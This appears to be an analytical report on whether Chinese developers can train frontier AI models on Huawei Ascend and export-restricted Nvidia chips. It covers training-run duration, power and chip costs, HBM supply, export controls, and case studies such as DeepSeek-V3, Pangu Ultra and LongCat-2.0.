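It is doubtful that developers think about duration in this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the argument on 95 runs, the longest of which took six months. Developers used chips that were two and a half years old on average. If they were trading time against chip quality, those who trained for longer should have used worse chips, but they did not. New chips also come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often doesn't get developers a better one. These findings are evidence against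 the argument as a description of how developers plan, but weaker evidence against it as an upper limit on training time, particularly since most of g comes from algorithms. In a reply to the post, a researcher at Epoch AI says that developers mainly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold.

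### What waiting costs

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this doubles the effective compute of the frontier in about 100 days. If a developer needs 200 days for a run that its rivals finish in 100, and they all start together, its model will be roughly 100 days behind the frontier when it is released. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best openly released model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks in October 2026. Another 100 days would lengthen that gap by about half.

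A longer run also occupies chips that researchers could use for experiments, which account for most of what developers spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and, at two smaller Chinese companies, 12.3 per cent (Z.ai) and 22.6 per cent (MiniMax). If a final run takes 10 per cent of a developer's chip time, doubling its length cuts the time left for experiments from 90 to 80 per cent of the total, a fall of a ninth. If it takes MiniMax's share, doubling its length cuts the time for experiments by 29 per cent.

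These losses are moderate because most experiments use far fewer chips than a final run, so a big cluster's network and failure problems barely affect them. The losses are larger if the cluster is slow on small jobs too. If it also ran those at half speed, the developer in the first example would do only 44 per cent as much experimental work. A developer who puts every chip into the final run can't experiment at all until that run ends.

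Mistakes also take longer to show on a slower cluster. According to *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 H100s. The first two days went smoothly and the loss kept falling, but after about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, tests showed that the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same point. Engineers found that the two chips sharing each layer had started from the same random numbers, which left their parts of the model correlated. They fixed the fault within a day and restarted training from zero.

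A slower cluster would have wasted the same amount of computation but more time. Losing an eleventh of the run means losing about 18 days if the run takes 200 days, compared with about nine if it takes 100. The predecessor could not have had this fault because it fit on one chip. Spreading a model over more chips creates more places where such errors can go unnoticed.

OpenAI had comparable trouble with GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes a team member who described crashes that came once every hundred or every thousand steps as "very easy to dismiss". Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that a rare bug in a summation routine silently produced wrong results and took a lot of work to isolate. Early on, the run's status display predicted that training would take about two years. The estimate came down as engineers removed the faults during the run, and OpenAI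 did not wait the full two years.

### Extending a run in stages

A developer can load a checkpoint on new hardware, change the settings and continue training, but the argument for a longest useful run assumes that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which developers put newly bought chips into a run already under way. With their older growth rates, this extends the longest useful run from 6.5 to 10.2 months.

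Training methods can also change during a run. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Google's TPU v5e chips for 2.7 trillion tokens, then moved it to a cluster of TPU v4s, raised the batch size by half and switched to a different learning-rate schedule. When the loss of its 32-billion-parameter model kept jumping, Marin tightened the limits on each update and later changed the architecture by adding a step that normalises values inside the attention layers. Developers also plan stages from the start. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, for example, describes training the model on another 100 billion tokens after the main pretraining so that it could handle longer texts, then training it on reasoning.

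Reinforcement learning extends the useful length of training further, since it starts from a pretrained model and can use methods developed after pretraining began. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that for GPT-5, OpenAI focused on scaling up this later training on a smaller model. A developer can also release a model after each stage, so it loses less attention and market share during a long run.

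Some choices remain hard to reverse, above all the size of the model, and better data can't improve the training that has already taken place. Suppose, then, that progress has two parts: methods that a developer must choose at the start, which improve at rate f, and methods that can go into a run at any time, which improve at rate a. Adding up the effective compute over the run and maximising it as before gives a best duration of

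ln(1 + a ÷ f) ÷ a

If threefold yearly progress is split equally between the two, a and f are both 0.55, and the best duration rises from 11 to 15 months. The minimum speed a cluster needs to match A's 100-day run by the same date falls from 61 to 48 per cent of A's speed, even though A also adopts the new methods. A cluster with half of A's useful speed could then just catch up, but only by training for more than 11 months.

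## Power, money and the supply of chips

The owner of Cluster B can accept a longer run, but first has to buy, house and power three times as many chips as the owner of Cluster A. For a Chinese developer in late 2026, electricity is one of the smaller extra costs, though it is the only one in Huang's account. The shortage of chips matters far more.

### Electricity and floor space

Suppose a developer wants 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of useful 16-bit arithmetic, which is what Cluster A delivers between failures at an MFU of 40 per cent. The table compares how much hardware this takes using Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The middle column assumes that Huawei's system reaches the same MFU. The last column assumes that it does a third less useful work per nominal FLOP, which is about what Cluster B lost to slower links and failures in the more favourable of the earlier cases.

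| | NVL72 | CloudMatrix, equally efficient | CloudMatrix, a third less efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 128,000 | 192,000 |
| Racks | 556 | 5,333 | 8,000 |
| Power | 81 MW | 186 MW | 280 MW |
| Price of the chips | $1.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Electricity for four years | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

The chip prices are calculated from Blablová and Rahman's estimates of speed per dollar. The electricity costs are based on an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in both countries. The power figures exclude cooling for the building.

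At equal efficiency, Huawei's system needs 2.3 times the power and almost ten times the racks. The chips account for only part of the extra power. Blablová and Rahman list 700 watts for the Ascend 910C, so 384 of them draw 269 kilowatts, less than half of the CloudMatrix's 559. In the NVL72, the accelerators draw about 60 per cent of the total. Huawei's much larger optical network probably explains a good part of the difference.

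Even so, the amounts of power are small for a large country. If Huawei's 2026 output of 1.5 million chips drew as much power per chip as a CloudMatrix does, it would need about 2.2 gigawatts. Two large nuclear reactors produce roughly that much, and China has dozens.

Power can still run short locally. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the H200s licensed for Chinese buyers have to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. By November about 600,000 were there. If each draws 700 watts, as an H100 does, the chips alone would need 420 megawatts.

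### Cost per useful FLOP

The combined cost of chips and electricity per unit of useful arithmetic is 2.2 times as high on the CloudMatrix as on the NVL72 if both systems are equally efficient, and 3.3 times as high if Huawei's system is a third less efficient. Free electricity for the Chinese developer would lower these ratios only to 1.9 and 2.9. Huang is right that power need not stop a Chinese developer, but free power would not make up for weaker chips, because chips cost much more than electricity and Huawei's are already more expensive per FLOP.

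These ratios depend on uncertain prices. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 is 3.4 times as fast per dollar in 4-bit arithmetic and about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. The two chips have equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds a smaller cost disadvantage for older and weaker chips. It estimates that the H200 has 70 per cent of the B300's 8-bit speed per dollar, and that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally fast Blackwell cluster. It puts the H200 only 16 per cent ahead of the 910C in speed per dollar. Together, the two speed-per-dollar figures imply that a FLOP/s from a 910C costs about 1.7 times as much as one from a B300. This somewhat understates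 the 910C's disadvantage, because the chip has no native support for the 8-bit format.

These comparisons of Huawei's chips all leave out the network. The CloudMatrix uses 18 transceivers per chip, so every $100 in the price of a transceiver adds $1,800 per chip. That is about 7 per cent of the roughly $26,000 that Blablová and Rahman's figures imply for a 910C.

The largest Chinese companies seem able to pay a premium of two or three times. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That total is about ten times the price of the chips in the table's middle column.

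Prices on China's unofficial market also indicate that chips are scarcer than money or power. By the end of October, sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That price buys about 9 billion FLOP/s per dollar, against the 29 billion that Blablová and Rahman estimated for the 910C. Buyers who pay it either can't get enough Ascends or expect far less useful work from them. If the server draws 10 kilowatts, a year's electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs less than 1 per cent of the purchase price.

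### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips would add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the share could be as high as 6 per cent, but no higher.

Epoch AI builds the 1.5 million from the memory available for each kind of chip. The last column below follows from the chips' speeds.

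| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest design, reaches 1 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, about half the speed of an H100. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach a factor of about 17.5 in 2027.

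The supply of HBM limits the number of chips more than anything else. The United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three leading manufacturers, from selling it to China. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the ban, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

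Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, had reportedly reached only risk production, an early run before a process has passed all its tests. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't disclose who makes it.

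Slower memory is less of a handicap in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's text before answering, and prefill resembles training in its demands on memory. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.7 for the H100. On that measure, it should train about as efficiently as an H100, though at half the speed. But Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models trained with reinforcement learning.

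### Why weak chips make a shortage worse

A slow chip can use as much silicon and memory as a much faster one. The 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Nvidia's B200 has two dies near the maximum size of about 850 square millimetres, but it is three times as fast, so the 910C needs more than twice as much silicon per FLOP/s. Matching one B200 also takes three 910C packages. If weaker links and more frequent failures then reduce useful work by a third, the developer needs 50% more chips, along with the silicon, memory and packaging for them.

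Smaller dies can save silicon, however. Defects fall at random on a wafer, the disc from which a factory cuts the dies. With D defects per square millimetre, the share of working dies is

yield = exp(−D × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres has a yield of 12 per cent. By the same formula, the 910C's dies would have a yield of 18 per cent and the 950's, at about 400 square millimetres, 35 per cent. Making the 950 instead of the 910C would give Huawei 3.3 times as many working dies per wafer and about twice the total computing speed, even though each 950 is slower than a 910C. This probably explains why Huawei made its new chip smaller. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but yields in China are certainly a problem. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of yields below 50 per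 cent at SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC for the same generation of process.

Saving wafers this way uses more HBM. A 950DT with 96 gigabytes, the version Epoch AI expects in 2026, uses about 190 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent. The 910C uses 168 and the B300 about 114. HBM is scarcer than wafers, which is one reason Huawei is giving half of its chips another kind of memory.

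Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM, separating the shortage of memory from the weakness of the chips. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of almost 200 times. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the gap in usable HBM to shrink to 11 times and Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would still leave a total gap of about 100 times. As China's memory supply improves, the weakness of the chips increasingly determines how much computing power that memory can support.

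### Huawei's targets and the best case

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. At twice the 950's speed, the 960 would roughly match Nvidia's H200. IFP had not expected any Huawei chip to do so before the last quarter of 2027. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960, so the 17.5-fold gap may apply for only part of 2027, unless Nvidia has a still faster chip by then.

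Faster chips won't necessarily mean more total computing power. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A training run would then need fewer chips, which makes networking and failures easier to manage, but it would use almost as much silicon per FLOP as before. Huawei doesn't plan to stack the logic of its Ascend chips in layers until 2030, whereas Nvidia is expected to do so in 2028, with denser circuits.

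Huawei reportedly aims to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei estimates that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but it gives no figures. Huawei also admits that it can't meet domestic demand.

The most favourable independent figure for 2026 comes from Patel and colleagues, who calculated in September 2025 that China could produce more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough HBM for every available logic die. Their actual forecast, with Chinese HBM alone, was 250,000 to 300,000. The whole difference is due to memory. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so 5 million chips would need 40 million stacks, and they expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate falls between these figures because Huawei still had some foreign HBM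 and found a use for slower memory.

Even 5 million 910Cs would be only 3.8 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of Nvidia's output for the year. Limited HBM supply is why Huawei produces so little, but removing that bottleneck would not be enough for it to match Nvidia's output.

Longer forecasts give a similar result. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, assuming China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million by 2028. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

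A breakthrough in memory could change these forecasts. Huawei is due to present a conference paper in February 2027 on an HBM design with twice as many data connections as current HBM4, according to World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠*. The design bonds five wafers directly together, which requires very precise alignment and makes high yields difficult. It is also still some way from volume production.

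### Nvidia's chips and the border

Imports could add far more chips than domestic factories, and both governments allowed some imports for most of 2026. In January, the United States introduced a case-by-case review that covers the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists further conditions, including testing in the United States and a cap of half the number Nvidia ships to American customers. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

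Beijing has been stricter than Washington. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips and has withheld approval for large imports. CNA reports that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by early November, while 600,000 remained in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 chips have about two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia, which had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the previous quarter, gave no reason. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy allowing H200 sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent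 Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Jensen Huang, who had resigned on 12 November, has since returned as chief executive, so Nvidia may resume shipments.

Renting chips abroad has also become harder. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling. The new American licensing limit for such data centres is 12 million TPP, the equivalent of only about 760 H100s. How much the limit reduces China's total computing power depends on enforcement.

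### How much one developer can gather

A country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to its largest possible training run unless one developer can get enough of them. Blablová and Rahman estimated in 2025 that all of China's Ascends together could in theory perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. They doubted that this was enough to create leading models, since dozens of developers shared the chips, used many of them to run finished models and had achieved poor MFU on large Ascend clusters.

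The next table divides Huawei's output for 2026 in the same way, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 100-day runs, and the MFU (0.4) and effective training time (0.9) first used for clusters A and B.

| Chips in one run | H100-equivalents | Useful compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s, as several companies received | 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Huawei's 2026 output split among 24 developers | 37,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
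| One full H200 allowance | 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei's entire 2026 output | 880,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |

By extrapolation, the largest current training runs use about 10²⁷ FLOP. To match that in 100 days, a single developer would need 37 per cent of the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026, or 55 per cent if the chips did a third less useful work. A 200-day run would halve these shares. The 550,000 Blackwell chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, which is more than Huawei produces in a year.

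The Chinese government could direct that many chips to one company. It already decides who may import H200s, and so far it has divided them among several companies. Officials also want companies to keep their H200s for training and run finished models on Chinese processors, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA. Under that policy, Ascends would free Nvidia chips for training but would not be used in the largest runs. The size of a developer's largest run would then depend more on how many H200s the developer can gather in one place than on how many weaker chips Huawei can make.

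## What has been trained on less dense hardware

Chinese developers have already trained large models on chips with reduced links and on chips made in China. Their results put numbers on losses that the earlier calculations for clusters A and B could only estimate, though nearly all of these numbers come from the developers themselves. To compare the runs, we can estimate the arithmetic in each as

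training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. A dense model uses all of its parameters, while a mixture of experts uses only a small fraction. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, so its figures are somewhat too low, especially for long texts.

### DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the United States banned exports of the H100 in 2022. The rules included a limit on the bandwidth between chips, so Nvidia reduced the H800's bandwidth, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) explains. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but its links inside a server carry about 200 gigabytes per second in each direction instead of 450. Its connection to other servers is no slower than the H100's. In late 2023 the United States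 replaced the bandwidth limit with the tests for total speed and performance density, which ruled out the H800 too.

DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train DeepSeek-V3, the mixture-of-experts model in the MLPerf benchmark. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and the engineers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a jump in the loss. By the formula, pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged 343 teraFLOP/s, or 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak. However, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers, and 343 teraFLOP/s is only 17 per cent of the chip's 8-bit peak.

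Several choices kept traffic off the weak links or hid it:

- **No tensor parallelism.** DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to do without the method that depends most on fast links. It divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips.
- **Restricted routing.** Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, but these may be on at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once for each server and then reaches the right chips over the links inside it.
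- **Overlapping passes.** A schedule called DualPipe combines the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so a chip can calculate for one while it exchanges data for the other.
- **Shorter numbers.** Activations travel to the experts in 8-bit numbers, which halves that part of the traffic.

These methods have drawbacks. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Huawei's engineers say that DualPipe doubles the memory needed for the model's fixed data and still leaves chips idle for part of each step.

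DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a developer can train efficiently with slower links between chips by designing the model around them, but weak evidence about large clusters of slow chips. DeepSeek used few chips and gave each a lot of work. Its batches grew to about 63 million tokens, or 30,720 per chip, compared with 160 per chip for Cluster A and 53 for Cluster B in the earlier example.

### Huawei's own models

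Huawei instead used slow chips in larger numbers. It trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of more than 50 per cent. If the chips were Ascend 910Bs, the predecessor of the 910C, the run would have lasted about 80 days at that utilisation.

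The engineers' main difficulty was idle time in the pipeline, which grows when many chips share a limited batch. In the main phase of training, they used batches of up to 8.4 million tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per chip. Idle time would have reached 30 per cent, but they reduced it to 6.8 per cent by giving each chip several smaller, interleaved groups of layers.

Huawei's reported MFU of above 50 per cent is higher than the 38 to 41 per cent that Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B on twice as many chips, all H100s. Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed the figure, and developers count the required arithmetic in different ways. But if it is roughly right, slow chips do not necessarily mean low utilisation at this scale.

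Huawei's next large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, allows a closer comparison with DeepSeek because it is nearly the same size as DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a training speed of 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that speed, processing DeepSeek-V3's training text would take 117 days, while DeepSeek took 54 days with about a third as many chips.

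Each H800 therefore did about six times as much useful arithmetic as each Ascend chip. The simulations for Pangu Ultra MoE assume the 910B, which Blablová and Rahman list at 376 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, against 989 for the H100. Peak 16-bit speed explains a factor of 2.6 of the sixfold gap, leaving a factor of 2.3. Most of that probably comes from DeepSeek's use of an 8-bit format, since 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H800's peak speed and Huawei's chips of that generation don't support the format natively.

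By the same formula, the Ascend chips delivered 57 teraFLOP/s each, or 15 per cent of the 910B's peak. That is close to the 17 per cent of peak 8-bit speed that DeepSeek got from its H800s. Huawei reports an MFU of 30 per cent, twice the formula's result, presumably because it counts attention and other operations that the formula omits, or used a slower version of the chip. Combining Huawei's figure with the formula would give an unreliable estimate of how long another run would take.

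### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Claims of training entirely on Chinese hardware go back to January 2024, when the speech-recognition company iFlytek presented its language model Spark 3.5. The company made the same claim a year later for its reasoning model Spark X1. Such models were exceptions. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024.

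More companies have since made similar claims. Zhipu, which develops the GLM language models, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. Hugging Face reports that Baidu continued the pretraining of a vision and language model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips. This is weaker evidence than training from scratch, because continued pretraining starts from a model that already works. Hugging Face also reports that Ant Group trained its Ling models on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon hardware, which shows that developers can combine different chips, but not how much the Chinese ones contributed.

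China Telecom has moved a series of models to Ascend. It trained its first TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s and later ones on clusters of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips, according to its *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes larger models, the largest with more than a trillion parameters. In late November 2026, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported that China Telecom had released Xing4.1-Preview, which it pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and anyone can download it.

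*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's engineers fitted this model to the 910C. They chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10 per cent because larger matrices keep the chip's matrix units busier. They also stopped using pipeline parallelism. Instead, each group of chips joined by fast links stores every layer in slices and assembles it when needed, and only averaged gradients travel between groups.

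In tests on 1,024 Ascend processors, this reduced a training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The result supports Liao's argument that fast links across hundreds of chips can partly make up for the chips' weakness, because assembling whole layers this way would be too slow on an ordinary network. But a better pipeline schedule had already cut the step to 34.2 seconds, so the new arrangement was only about 8 per cent faster than the best alternative tested. The engineers also used texts of 262,144 tokens, far longer than those in most pretraining, so the gain may differ for shorter texts.

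### Fifty thousand accelerators

The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims the largest cluster. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that the company used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators for LongCat-2.0. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. These figures imply about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than for Pangu Ultra.

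Meituan does not name the chip. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, infers that it is an Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. The newsletter xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, notes that others infer the 910C from a figure of 64 gigabytes per die. Both inferences could describe similar hardware, because a 910C contains two dies, each with 64 gigabytes and about the speed of a 910B. If Meituan counts each die as an accelerator, its 50,000 "accelerators" could be 25,000 complete 910Cs.

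Efficiency is also uncertain, but the model card lists pretraining at "millions of accelerator-days". Cunningham estimates 1.7 million, or about 33 days, by combining the simple FLOP formula with Huawei's MFU of 30 per cent and an allowance for failures. At the 57 teraFLOP/s per accelerator that Pangu Ultra MoE reached by the same formula, LongCat-2.0 would have needed about 2 million accelerator-days even without interruptions, or 41 days on 50,000 chips, which fits the model card better. If the total was 2 million or more, Meituan averaged no more than about 15 per cent of a 910B's peak per accelerator, including time lost to failures.

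Meituan also reports that it never had to roll back the run and had no irrecoverable jumps in the loss. The run could still have been interrupted, because a job can crash, load its latest checkpoint and continue. At the failure rate of the H100s that trained Llama 3, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure about once an hour, or nearly 1,000 in 41 days. Meituan has not published how many failures it had or how much time it lost to them. As Cunningham points out, nobody can independently check Meituan's claim.

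Still, finishing such a run would require software that survives frequent failures. Meituan describes some of this software, including checks for random memory errors and calculations that produce the same result every time. It also says arranging the cluster in groups of up to 48 servers with fast links raised training speed by about 30 per cent. If the account is accurate, LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence so far that tens of thousands of Chinese chips can work together in one cluster.

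The finished model is competent but not leading. In Meituan's own comparison, it scores 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gap can't be attributed to the chips, because data and training methods also affect the score.

### DeepSeek and Ascend

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its reasoning model R1 on Ascend chips after Chinese authorities encouraged it to do so. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but technical problems persisted and DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Industry sources blamed unstable hardware, slower links between chips and inferior software.

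By then Huawei had already reported finishing Pangu Ultra on 8,192 chips. If both accounts are true, the hardware could support a large run, but an outside developer couldn't easily move its training to it. Huawei's engineers wrote the software, and for the later Pangu Ultra MoE they chose the model's design by simulating how fast about 10,000 candidates would run on the chip. DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia's 8-bit arithmetic and communication software.

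Less is known about V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek optimised it for Ascend and that Reuters later reported that some of its training used Ascend chips. "Training" could mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or generating synthetic text, and neither Huawei nor DeepSeek has specified which. The later stages suit weaker hardware better because much of the work is producing answers on separate groups of chips.

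Outside teams have since carried out some of these later stages on Ascend. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, June 2026) reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs adjusted all the parameters of the largest V4 model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which probably concerns the same project, describes using Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to train V4 further on specialised text and examples. Such training is harder than running the model, since the chips must calculate and exchange gradients, but it involves far less text than pretraining. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

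According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Neither number is confirmed. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but not for training. Using a model, he estimates that a GB300 trains eight to ten times as fast as a 910C or an Ascend 950DT, though this rests partly on assumed losses from communication and failures.

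If the transcript is right, the number of chips alone would not explain why DeepSeek kept pretraining on Nvidia hardware. If the 16,000 chips are 910Cs and each does twice the work that a 910B did for Pangu Ultra MoE, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about three weeks. A larger model would take longer, but reliability, software and DeepSeek's other uses for the chips seem to matter at least as much as speed.

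DeepSeek may try again with its next model, V5, which it plans to pretrain on the Ascend 950, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The plan is unconfirmed, and according to the same article, DeepSeek previously used Chinese chips mainly for inference.

### Immature software or weak hardware

Ascend's software, CANN, appeared in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report complaints that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their training code. If software causes most of the losses, they should shrink as CANN matures, even if the chips get no faster.

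Pangu Ultra MoE supports this explanation in part. Without changing the chips, Huawei's engineers raised MFU from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent, a gain of 59 per cent:

| Change | Additional speed |
|---|---|
| Recalculating less and moving some data to the servers' main memory | 16% |
| Hiding more communication behind calculation | 11% |
| Reducing delays in the ordinary processors that send work to the accelerators | 16% |
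| Combining small operations into larger ones | 6% |

Only one of these changes concerns the network. The gain is about as large as the one Nvidia's engineers achieved on H100s during 2024, so low initial utilisation is not unique to Ascend. But many developers had already worked on CUDA for years, while improvements to Ascend software depend largely on Huawei and a few customers.

The 910B's ratings also suggest that slow links and memory do not explain all of its low utilisation. The 910B is slower than an H100 and has slower links, but by Blablová and Rahman's figures, it has about 28 per cent more memory bandwidth for each unit of 16-bit speed, and 15 per cent more bandwidth on its fast links. China Telecom's Ascend servers used 200-gigabit network connections. If each chip had its own, it had about 30 per cent more network bandwidth for each unit of 16-bit speed than an H100 with a 400-gigabit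 card.

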